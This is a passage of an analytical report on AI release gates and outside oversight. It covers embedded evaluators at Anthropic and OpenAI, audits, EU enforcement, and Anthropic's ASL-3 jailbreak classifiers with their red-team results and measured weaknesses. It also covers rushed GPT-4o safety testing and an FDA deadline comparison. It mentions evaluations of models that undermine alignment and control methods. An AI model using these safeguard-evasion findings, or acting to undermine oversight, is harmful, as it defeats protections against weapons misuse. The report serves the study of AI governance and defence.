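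Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They see a nearly complete report, judge whether the public redactions are reasonable, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the review isn't designed to delay a release. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, normally after the executives have approved it, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company hopes the review will be finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later. It calls the practice an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it, much as Joseph had said two years earlier.

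METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, shows what a reviewer can do on these terms. According to the review, METR's reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and they got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then updated its review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, so the review seems to have influenced what Anthropic wrote. It can't have influenced the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model went on sale in February and METR published the review in May.

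### Auditing a company against its own policy

Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures is an audit of this kind. If the hypothetical company cut its red-teaming from ten days to four without breaking its policy, the auditor would have to report that it had complied.

A procedural audit is better at finding where a company isn't doing what it said it was. An auditor who compared Anthropic's list of protections with a sample of traffic might have found that bioweapons filters were missing from contractors' exchanges, without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

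Some American states are making audits compulsory. California passed auditing laws in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so it can't have affected any launch so far. An annual audit is also unlikely to delay a particular launch, because it happens at the same time each year regardless of the company's release schedule. That protects auditors from launch pressure, but they may reach their verdict months after a model goes on sale.

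The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Either an auditor who reads records once a year or a team that works inside the company would satisfy that pledge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public.

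### Evaluators who work inside the company

Amodei had gone further on 12 September, committing Anthropic to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One source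 said Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

A week later Anthropic announced that METR had started. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with the redactions.

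Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

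OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned and under control.

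In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit lab Transluce gives unusually detailed terms for its review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Its staff will spend six weeks on the review, starting in early December. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the limits affected its conclusions. It says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

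In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, seems to be doing something close to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Judging by the published terms, he is right that OpenAI has given less than Altman promised. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

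Embedding solves part of the deadline problem, because METR's team can follow a model from training onwards and doesn't have to learn everything in the last days before a launch. The OpenAI pilots, however, end after a fixed number of weeks, which puts some time pressure on the evaluators even if no launch is due.

Embedding evaluators in a company doesn't give them authority over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a government. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. An embedded team could still affect a launch by telling the public that the safeguards were inadequate, but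 only if it published in time and the company cared enough about the reaction to wait.

### A regulator with the power to refuse

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own arrangements. It thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. National regulation could do this, with countries coordinating their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. A strict verdict would also put a careful company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to satisfy the same regulator.

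The European Commission has some of these powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Act creates a threat of removal after release.

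That threat could still make a company wait. If the hypothetical company launches on day 20 without finished safeguards, it avoids a delay that would cost it $150 million. If the Commission then took the model off the market for 60 days, the company would lose $600 million, so launching early is the worse choice if the company thinks withdrawal is more than 25% likely. But the $600 million figure assumes a worldwide withdrawal, and the Commission's powers cover only the EU market. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, withdrawal would cost $120 million, which is less than the delay even if withdrawal were certain. A fine could make up the difference.

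American states can take AI companies to court. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can make a company more careful about its next model, but California filed this one months after the breach of Hugging Face.

### How well the objections hold up

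Joseph's objection about expertise is weaker than it was in 2024. Several organisations now do this work, and METR assessed four companies in a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The shortage now is of staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR is now dividing its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI, which leaves fewer people for each.

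Confidentiality has proved manageable, though more so at some companies than others. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and considered having employees watch them work. At Anthropic, METR instead keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. This answers much of the objection without giving the company control over the findings. OpenAI's terms resolve less of the problem. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo also can't publish what those employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce will at least give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people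 with some power over OpenAI will see evidence that the public can't.

Nobody has solved the problem of auditors who depend on their clients. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against this kind of additional business. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $5 million a year from the hypothetical company and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If refusing to certify a model makes the firm 20 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, the refusal costs it $10 million on average, or two years' fees. That is far less than the $150 million at stake for the company, but it might matter more to a small firm.

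Refusing payment from a developer doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment it hopes to do next year. Personal ties can also limit independence. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw. A public body could reduce evaluators' dependence on developers by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding this work.

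The worry about slower releases hasn't been tested yet, because none of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI has to approve a launch. If an outside certifier took 30 days to do the testing and certification that the hypothetical company does in 10, the launch would slip from day 35 to day 55, costing the company another $200 million. An embedded team that had followed the work from the start might finish in the same 10 days as the company's staff.

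Even a fast team could be busy when a company needs it. If three companies finish their safeguards on the same day and must all use one team that takes 10 days per certification, the last company waits 20 days before its certification starts. If delay costs it $10 million a day, it would have good reason to help pay for a second team.

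## Whether gates produced safeguards that would not otherwise exist

Supporters say a release gate makes a company build safeguards that it would otherwise put off. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3, is the clearest test of this claim. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy deserves credit for the safeguards only if they are effective.

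### What Anthropic built

The deployment half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to make Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its knowledge of these weapons. Besides making the four arguments described earlier, Anthropic had to plan how to monitor the safeguards after launch, set terms for exempting trusted customers, and make sure the protections applied where partner companies hosted the model.

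In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took "robust" to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block every path or stop every attack, because it thought the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also set no numerical target, since nobody has real-world data to estimate the risk.

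Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get around a model's refusals on most questions in a subject. It thought a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

Its main defence is the classifier guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains one. Staff write a list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemistry, the list allows the properties of household chemicals and forbids ways of acquiring restricted ones. A language model turns the list into a large set of example questions and answers, and the researchers add translated, reworded and disguised versions. The guard learns from these examples to tell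 harmful exchanges from harmless ones. One guard checks questions and another checks answers, and the one checking answers can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it.

At first, the safeguards on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), although the capability threshold also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't intend the safeguards to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, or to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

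Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, so it added ways to find them and fix the weaknesses they exploit. Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer, but they can show what the real-time safeguards missed. A bug bounty pays outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. Anthropic can exempt customers with a legitimate need from some of the blocking after vetting them.

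When a new jailbreak turns up, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the guard to block them. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Retraining on the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building and checking the new guard took less than three hours, though deploying it could take days. The retrained guard also blocked 21.5% of a set of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

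### How well the guards worked

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Each attacker had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safety training would give. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,700 hours. None of their 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. One seemed to at first, but a fault in the software around the guard had let some text through after the guard flagged it.

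This prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it. The researchers then built a more selective version for chemical weapons. Its refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it used 23.7% more computing to answer. In an automated test using attacks it hadn't met in training, the guards cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. But nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version by hand, so the best result against human attackers comes from a different system than the low figures for refusals and added computing.

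A later public challenge tested safeguards of this kind with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, which took these skilled participants an average of about 50 hours each.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's older guards with three newer designs. The newer guards read questions and answers together rather than separately, which makes disguised requests easier to spot. A two-stage design saves money by running a small classifier on everything and a larger one only on suspicious exchanges. The cheapest design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the main model. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model already produces those numbers.

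| Design | Computing cost (older guards = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older guards | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older safeguards added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured to the compute needed to run a model, the newest ones add less than 1%.

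The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the newest design in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 expected at the older guards' rate. If the new design were no better, a result this good would still occur about 12% of the time. In more than 1,700 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's staff ran both studies and chose the questions, although outsiders did most of the attacking.

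### Anthropic's argument that this was enough

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of Opus 4's safeguards to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would usually find and fix them quickly. If those days came at random, someone who spent 60 days working on a weapon could still get up to 12 days of help from the model. Anthropic thought the remaining risk was lower than this suggests, because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

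One study gave 24 people with technical backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. The people with the jailbroken model did no better than those with the internet alone, while those with the model without safeguards did significantly better.

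This is encouraging, but with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The extra day given to the people with the jailbroken model makes the result more encouraging, though they got it because technical problems had interrupted their access. Anthropic also warned that the result might not apply to other jailbreaks.

The company admitted several other weaknesses. Most of the human testing had been on earlier guards. Those on Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. The new guards blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked against an early version, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. That is reassuring about old attacks, but attackers will invent new ones. Anthropic was also less confident in its protection against someone who needed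 only a little help, or who took a route to a weapon that it had not studied.

The argument also depended on the safeguards running wherever people used the model. Anthropic said it would keep checking that its safeguards worked consistently across its products, but it later discovered the 133 million unfiltered exchanges with contractors.

The tests are fairly good evidence that Anthropic removed the easy option of copying a jailbreak from the internet, but they don't show that the safeguards would stop a patient expert.

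### Did the policy cause the work?

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. Karnofsky says the company's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. He thinks that without such a policy, some people at Anthropic would have cared about jailbreaks and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak because it needed help from many departments.

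Anthropic wrote the policy and Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind it, so both have an interest in it looking effective. But the explanation that the policy produced this work predates the argument over the 2026 rewrite. Sharma and colleagues noted in January 2025 that they did their research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. Karnofsky also says he is unsure whether resisting this kind of jailbreak was worth all the effort, which makes his claim that the policy produced the effort more credible.

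The order of events is also consistent with the gate having produced the safeguards. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic concluded that its models would soon be near or past the threshold. It decided to give its next, most advanced model the new protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. The company started work before the requirement could delay a launch, which is what supporters hope a gate will lead companies to do.

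In May 2025 Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged to be well short of the threshold. It left that model under the older ASL-2 standard, which relied mainly on training the model to refuse. The classifiers already existed, so Anthropic could presumably have run them on Sonnet 4 too. Its decision not to suggests that the policy determined which models got the classifiers, even if researchers might have invented them without it. But a company with no policy might also have protected only its most dangerous model, to save money and avoid annoying customers.

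Even if the policy caused the work, Karnofsky may be right that the leadership's public backing mattered more than the threat of a delayed launch. The 2026 rewrite doesn't settle this because, as GovAI notes, it still requires ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Nobody has yet seen whether the company would keep those protections if it were free to remove them.

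Later improvements to the guards are easier to explain. Once a company has to run a guard, it saves money by making it cheaper and keeps customers by refusing fewer harmless requests. Ordinary commercial pressure would produce a cut like the large one Cunningham and colleagues made in the computing the guards needed. That pressure gives a company less reason to spend months looking for jailbreaks that customers will never notice. If the policy made a difference after launch, it probably did so by keeping the red-teaming going while engineers made the guards cheaper.

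### What other companies did

Every leading company with similar models has a safety policy, so there is no company without one to compare them with. The nearest substitute is to compare companies whose policies and safeguards differed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, compares four such companies. Until that May, all four had said their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Three months later, all four said their best models might have them.

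| Company | Model | What it published about preventing misuse | What it said about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A plan and test results | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not insiders who can get access to the weights |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A plan and test results | Risks "sufficiently minimized", with no list of attackers |
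| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Almost nothing | Meets the second of RAND's five security levels |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025, with safeguards announced in August | That it had "filters" | Protected against motivated attackers other than states |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks for the user, as having "High" capability in biology. Its safeguards have two stages, like Anthropic's. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and OpenAI then checks those with a method that uses more computing power. AI Lab Watch thought both companies had decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though neither had made a complete case that its model was safe. It couldn't judge Google DeepMind's safeguards from what the company had published. It doubted xAI's claims, partly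 because Grok didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent.

All four companies had written safety policies, so the table can't show what happens without one. It does show that having a policy doesn't guarantee good safeguards, or even a description of them. The timing is also hard to interpret. Three companies announced safeguards within three months of Anthropic, perhaps because their own policies required them, because Anthropic had shown that they were affordable, or because models had become dangerous enough to worry any company.

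Greenblatt thinks o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3, but had much weaker safeguards. He has put the chance for o3 at perhaps 35%, if its users got the most out of it. At those odds, Anthropic's default for uncertain cases would have required safeguards, while OpenAI's framework had no such default. If he is right, this difference in policy is part of the reason similar models got different protection.

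This is some of the best evidence that the details of a gate matter, but it depends on Greenblatt's estimate of what the models could do, which outsiders can't easily check. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models scored almost perfectly on most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, so those tests no longer separate one company's model from another's. A test of practical virology was an exception, and Greenblatt relied partly on it.

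A company's announcement that a model may be dangerous doesn't establish that this finding led to its safeguards. OpenAI may have built its biology safeguards because it found that ChatGPT agent might be dangerous, or it may have been more willing to announce this because the safeguards were nearly finished and the finding would no longer delay the launch. The public record would be the same in both cases, and only dated internal documents could show which came first.

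### Security

The other half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. Karnofsky thinks the policy led the company to build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he considers a clear benefit. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, employees now need a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expires automatically.

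The most unusual control is the limit on outgoing data, which works because the weights are so large. A thief copying a one-terabyte model at a gigabyte a second would need about 17 minutes. A limit of a megabyte a second would lengthen the theft to more than 11 days, giving security staff time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic's limits were preliminary and not yet this strict, but to set them it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

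This limit is more likely than most of the other controls to have resulted from the policy. Anthropic described many of those controls as established practice at other security-conscious organisations. A fast-growing company also has good commercial reasons to protect its most valuable secrets, so it would probably have adopted many of them anyway.

The security result is also harder to verify than the deployment result, because anyone can try to jailbreak Claude but outsiders can't legally try to steal its weights. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need, but this figure doesn't show how well they protect the weights. Anthropic also met the standard only after narrowing it, which Greenblatt says it did a week before the announcement.

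AI Lab Watch considered Anthropic's security adequate for its models at the time, if the company's description was accurate. It found Google DeepMind's security claim believable but the claimed level of security too low, and it found xAI's claim very implausible. Gates therefore seem to have improved security across the industry less than they improved misuse filters, at least by mid-2025. One likely reason is that filters cost less and interfere less with a company's daily work.

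### What the policy named and what mattered most

Developers give priority to the safeguards a gate names, so a gate magnifies its writers' mistakes as well as their good judgements. Karnofsky worries, for example, that ASL-3 drew effort away from dull security work. He considers the data limit a reasonable bet, but is no longer sure that protecting weights was the best security priority. He also wonders whether the classifiers, which made Anthropic's models very hard to misuse on a few subjects, would have been better used to give moderate protection on many more.

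AI Lab Watch regards misuse through a company's own products as a fairly small problem, because companies largely know how to prevent it. It considers states stealing the weights and powerful models pursuing their own goals to be much greater concerns. If that is right, the gate most clearly succeeded against one of the less important risks.

Release gates may be hard to write for misaligned models, because a gate needs a condition that a company can check before launch. Anthropic can pay people to attack a safeguard and count how often they succeed, but it has no equally direct way to check whether a model has dangerous goals. Its 2025 policy accordingly covered jailbreaks in far more detail. For misaligned models, it required only an affirmative case, and only once a model crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic later dropped that requirement.

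Yet AI Lab Watch thought Anthropic was doing some good work on misalignment well before that requirement applied. Some safety research gets done without a gate, perhaps because staff care about it or because it also improves products. Gates may make the most difference when a safeguard needs cooperation from people with other priorities, as the classifiers did.

Karnofsky hopes that what Anthropic learned from the classifiers will help it prevent more serious misuse later. That would make the narrow focus less of a drawback, but it would do little to protect against theft by states. Of the four companies, only Anthropic said it wanted to achieve that protection, and AI Lab Watch didn't think it was on track to have it in time.

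## Whether deadlines weaken the safety check

Anthropic had time to develop its classifiers because it started before a launch depended on them. OpenAI had much less time in May 2024, during the first big test of its Preparedness Framework. Its leaders had already chosen a launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, and the testers got about a week.

### One week for GPT-4o

That summer, three people told The Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated the tests as an afterthought.

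A representative of the preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. He had expected the time to be short. In April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team began dry runs a few weeks ahead and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

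The team did as much as it could before the model was ready, which is part of what supporters of release gates hope for. The fallback also made it easier to report a bad result, because OpenAI could still have launched on time, with some loss of quality. But the fallback would have helped only if the danger was new in the latest version, and it gave the advisers no more time to think.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness representative didn't think his team had skimped on the tests either, but recalled that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

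Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, gave a harsher account in Fortune that October. One of their sources said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time said the date couldn't change. OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference on 14 May, and did so on 13 May. According to these sources, it hadn't finished or verified all of its safety tests by then, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. OpenAI denied this account and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

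A steady loss of revenue puts the same pressure on testers every day, but a rival's event puts the most pressure on them just before it happens. The hypothetical company loses $10 million for each day it delays. Suppose that launching before a rival's conference is also worth $100 million in publicity, and that launching even one day late forfeits all of it. The day of testing that makes the company miss the conference then costs $110 million, and each later day costs $10 million. A certifier who wants one more day therefore faces much less resistance once the company has missed the conference.

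GPT-4o was also tested before and after the hurried week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to the model from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch, though with versions at different stages of training, and another six weeks after it. Some of the later work probably concerned features that customers couldn't use yet. OpenAI held back the new voice functions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* attributed their delay until the autumn to continuing safety tests. Safety work therefore delayed a feature that OpenAI demonstrated at the launch, but not the launch itself.

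### The persuasion score

After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion, according to one of Fortune's sources. Persuasion is a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated the model "medium" and had said it wouldn't release any model rated "high", but the researcher told colleagues that GPT-4o might be "high". The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this timeline, and Kahn and colleagues say multiple sources independently confirmed those parts.

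OpenAI accepts that some tests after the launch gave higher ratings, but says those tests had a methodological flaw and the original rating was right. It also points out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That would be good evidence against an obvious danger, but it is weak evidence about persuasion, because someone who changes their vote after reading a misleading AI-written argument may never know they were misled.

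Outsiders can't tell which tests were right. But on either account, OpenAI had two conflicting results and had to work out which to believe when the model was already on sale. With a few more weeks it might have run both sets of tests and found any flaw before launching. If the later tests were wrong, those weeks would have gained OpenAI only confidence. If they were right, OpenAI released a model that its own rules should have stopped. (OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework, so a new model wouldn't face this limit.)

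### o1, and the tests of 2025

Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that was better at reasoning and mathematics. Many staff thought it wasn't ready, according to Kahn and colleagues. One source said that Altman insisted on a quick release largely because he wanted to impress investors while OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion. The team that refines a model after its main training, to make it more helpful and safer, would normally have finished before the launch, but it was still working on o1 afterward.

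Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release, saying it had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. They had some interest in saying so because they oversee the company's safety decisions, but unlike Fortune's sources, they spoke under their own names.

The o1 case is weaker evidence about safety testing than the GPT-4o case. Some of the staff who objected thought the model wasn't safe enough, but they also thought its performance was too inconsistent. Others objected that nobody had really turned it into a product. A model can have the last two problems and still be safe. Nobody reported how long the safety tests took or which of them OpenAI shortened.

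According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models, citing eight people familiar with the matter. It also reported that testers had less time and fewer resources, and that their work had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

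When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about this report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. That response doesn't really address the complaint, because a team could follow the framework in either six months or six days.

### Was a week too short?

It is fairly clear that OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o, because a representative of the team responsible for them agreed that the timing was tight. Whether the hurry led to a wrong decision is much less clear. Most of the critics were anonymous, and unhappy employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to reporters. The Post, Fortune and the Financial Times may also have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent. Nobody seems to have traced any harm to a rushed test, and it isn't known what a longer one would have found.

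Shortening a test matters more when the model is more likely to be dangerous. Suppose a month of testing would catch a dangerous ability 90% of the time, and a week would catch it 60% of the time. If there is a 2% chance that the model has the ability, cutting the month to a week raises the chance that the model has it and testing misses it from 0.2% to 0.8%. If there is a 30% chance, the same cut raises it from 3% to 12%.

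GPT-4o was probably closer to the first case, since even the employees who complained expected it to pass. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their best models would help someone make a biological weapon. If OpenAI was still testing for only a few days by then, that is more worrying than what happened with GPT-4o.

Calendar time can also be a poor measure of effort. A hundred people testing for a week put in about as many hours as four people testing for six months. OpenAI could reuse tests that it had to invent for GPT-4, and it now relies partly on automated tests, which are faster. The fall from six months to a few days therefore overstates how much less thorough the testing became, though these factors don't explain why testers themselves thought it was worse.

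Extra people can't speed up every kind of test. An attacker often learns from one failed attempt what to try next, so ten attackers working for a day may not find what one would find in ten days. The four people who fully beat Anthropic's public challenge needed an average of about 50 hours, more than a normal working week. A test lasting less than a week could easily end before even a skilled attacker succeeds.

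Anthropic extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six. This gave its testers more time, but a model could also improve for longer before a full assessment.

The outside evaluators who agreed terms with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have access for weeks or months rather than days. But their access doesn't end with a particular launch, so its length is not evidence of whether the time for testing finished models has recovered since 2025. To show that, a company would have to publish the date testers first got the final version and the hours they spent on it. The GPT-4o system card gives neither for OpenAI's own hurried tests.

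### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for much longer than AI companies, and they record which products later turn out to be harmful. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or six months for the most important drugs. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997. If the FDA missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars.

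In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time, according to CTV News. Drugs approved in those two months, including the painkiller Vioxx, were four to five times as likely as drugs approved earlier or later to need a serious new safety warning or to leave the market for safety reasons. Vioxx's maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

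The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. Its own figures showed slightly more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug division, said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always turn one down. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

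Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted leaving out four or five serious warnings but said the FDA had also missed many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Version | Severe safety problems, approved near the deadline | Severe safety problems, approved at other times | Odds ratio (calculated from the percentages) |
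|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | About 5 |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | About 3 |

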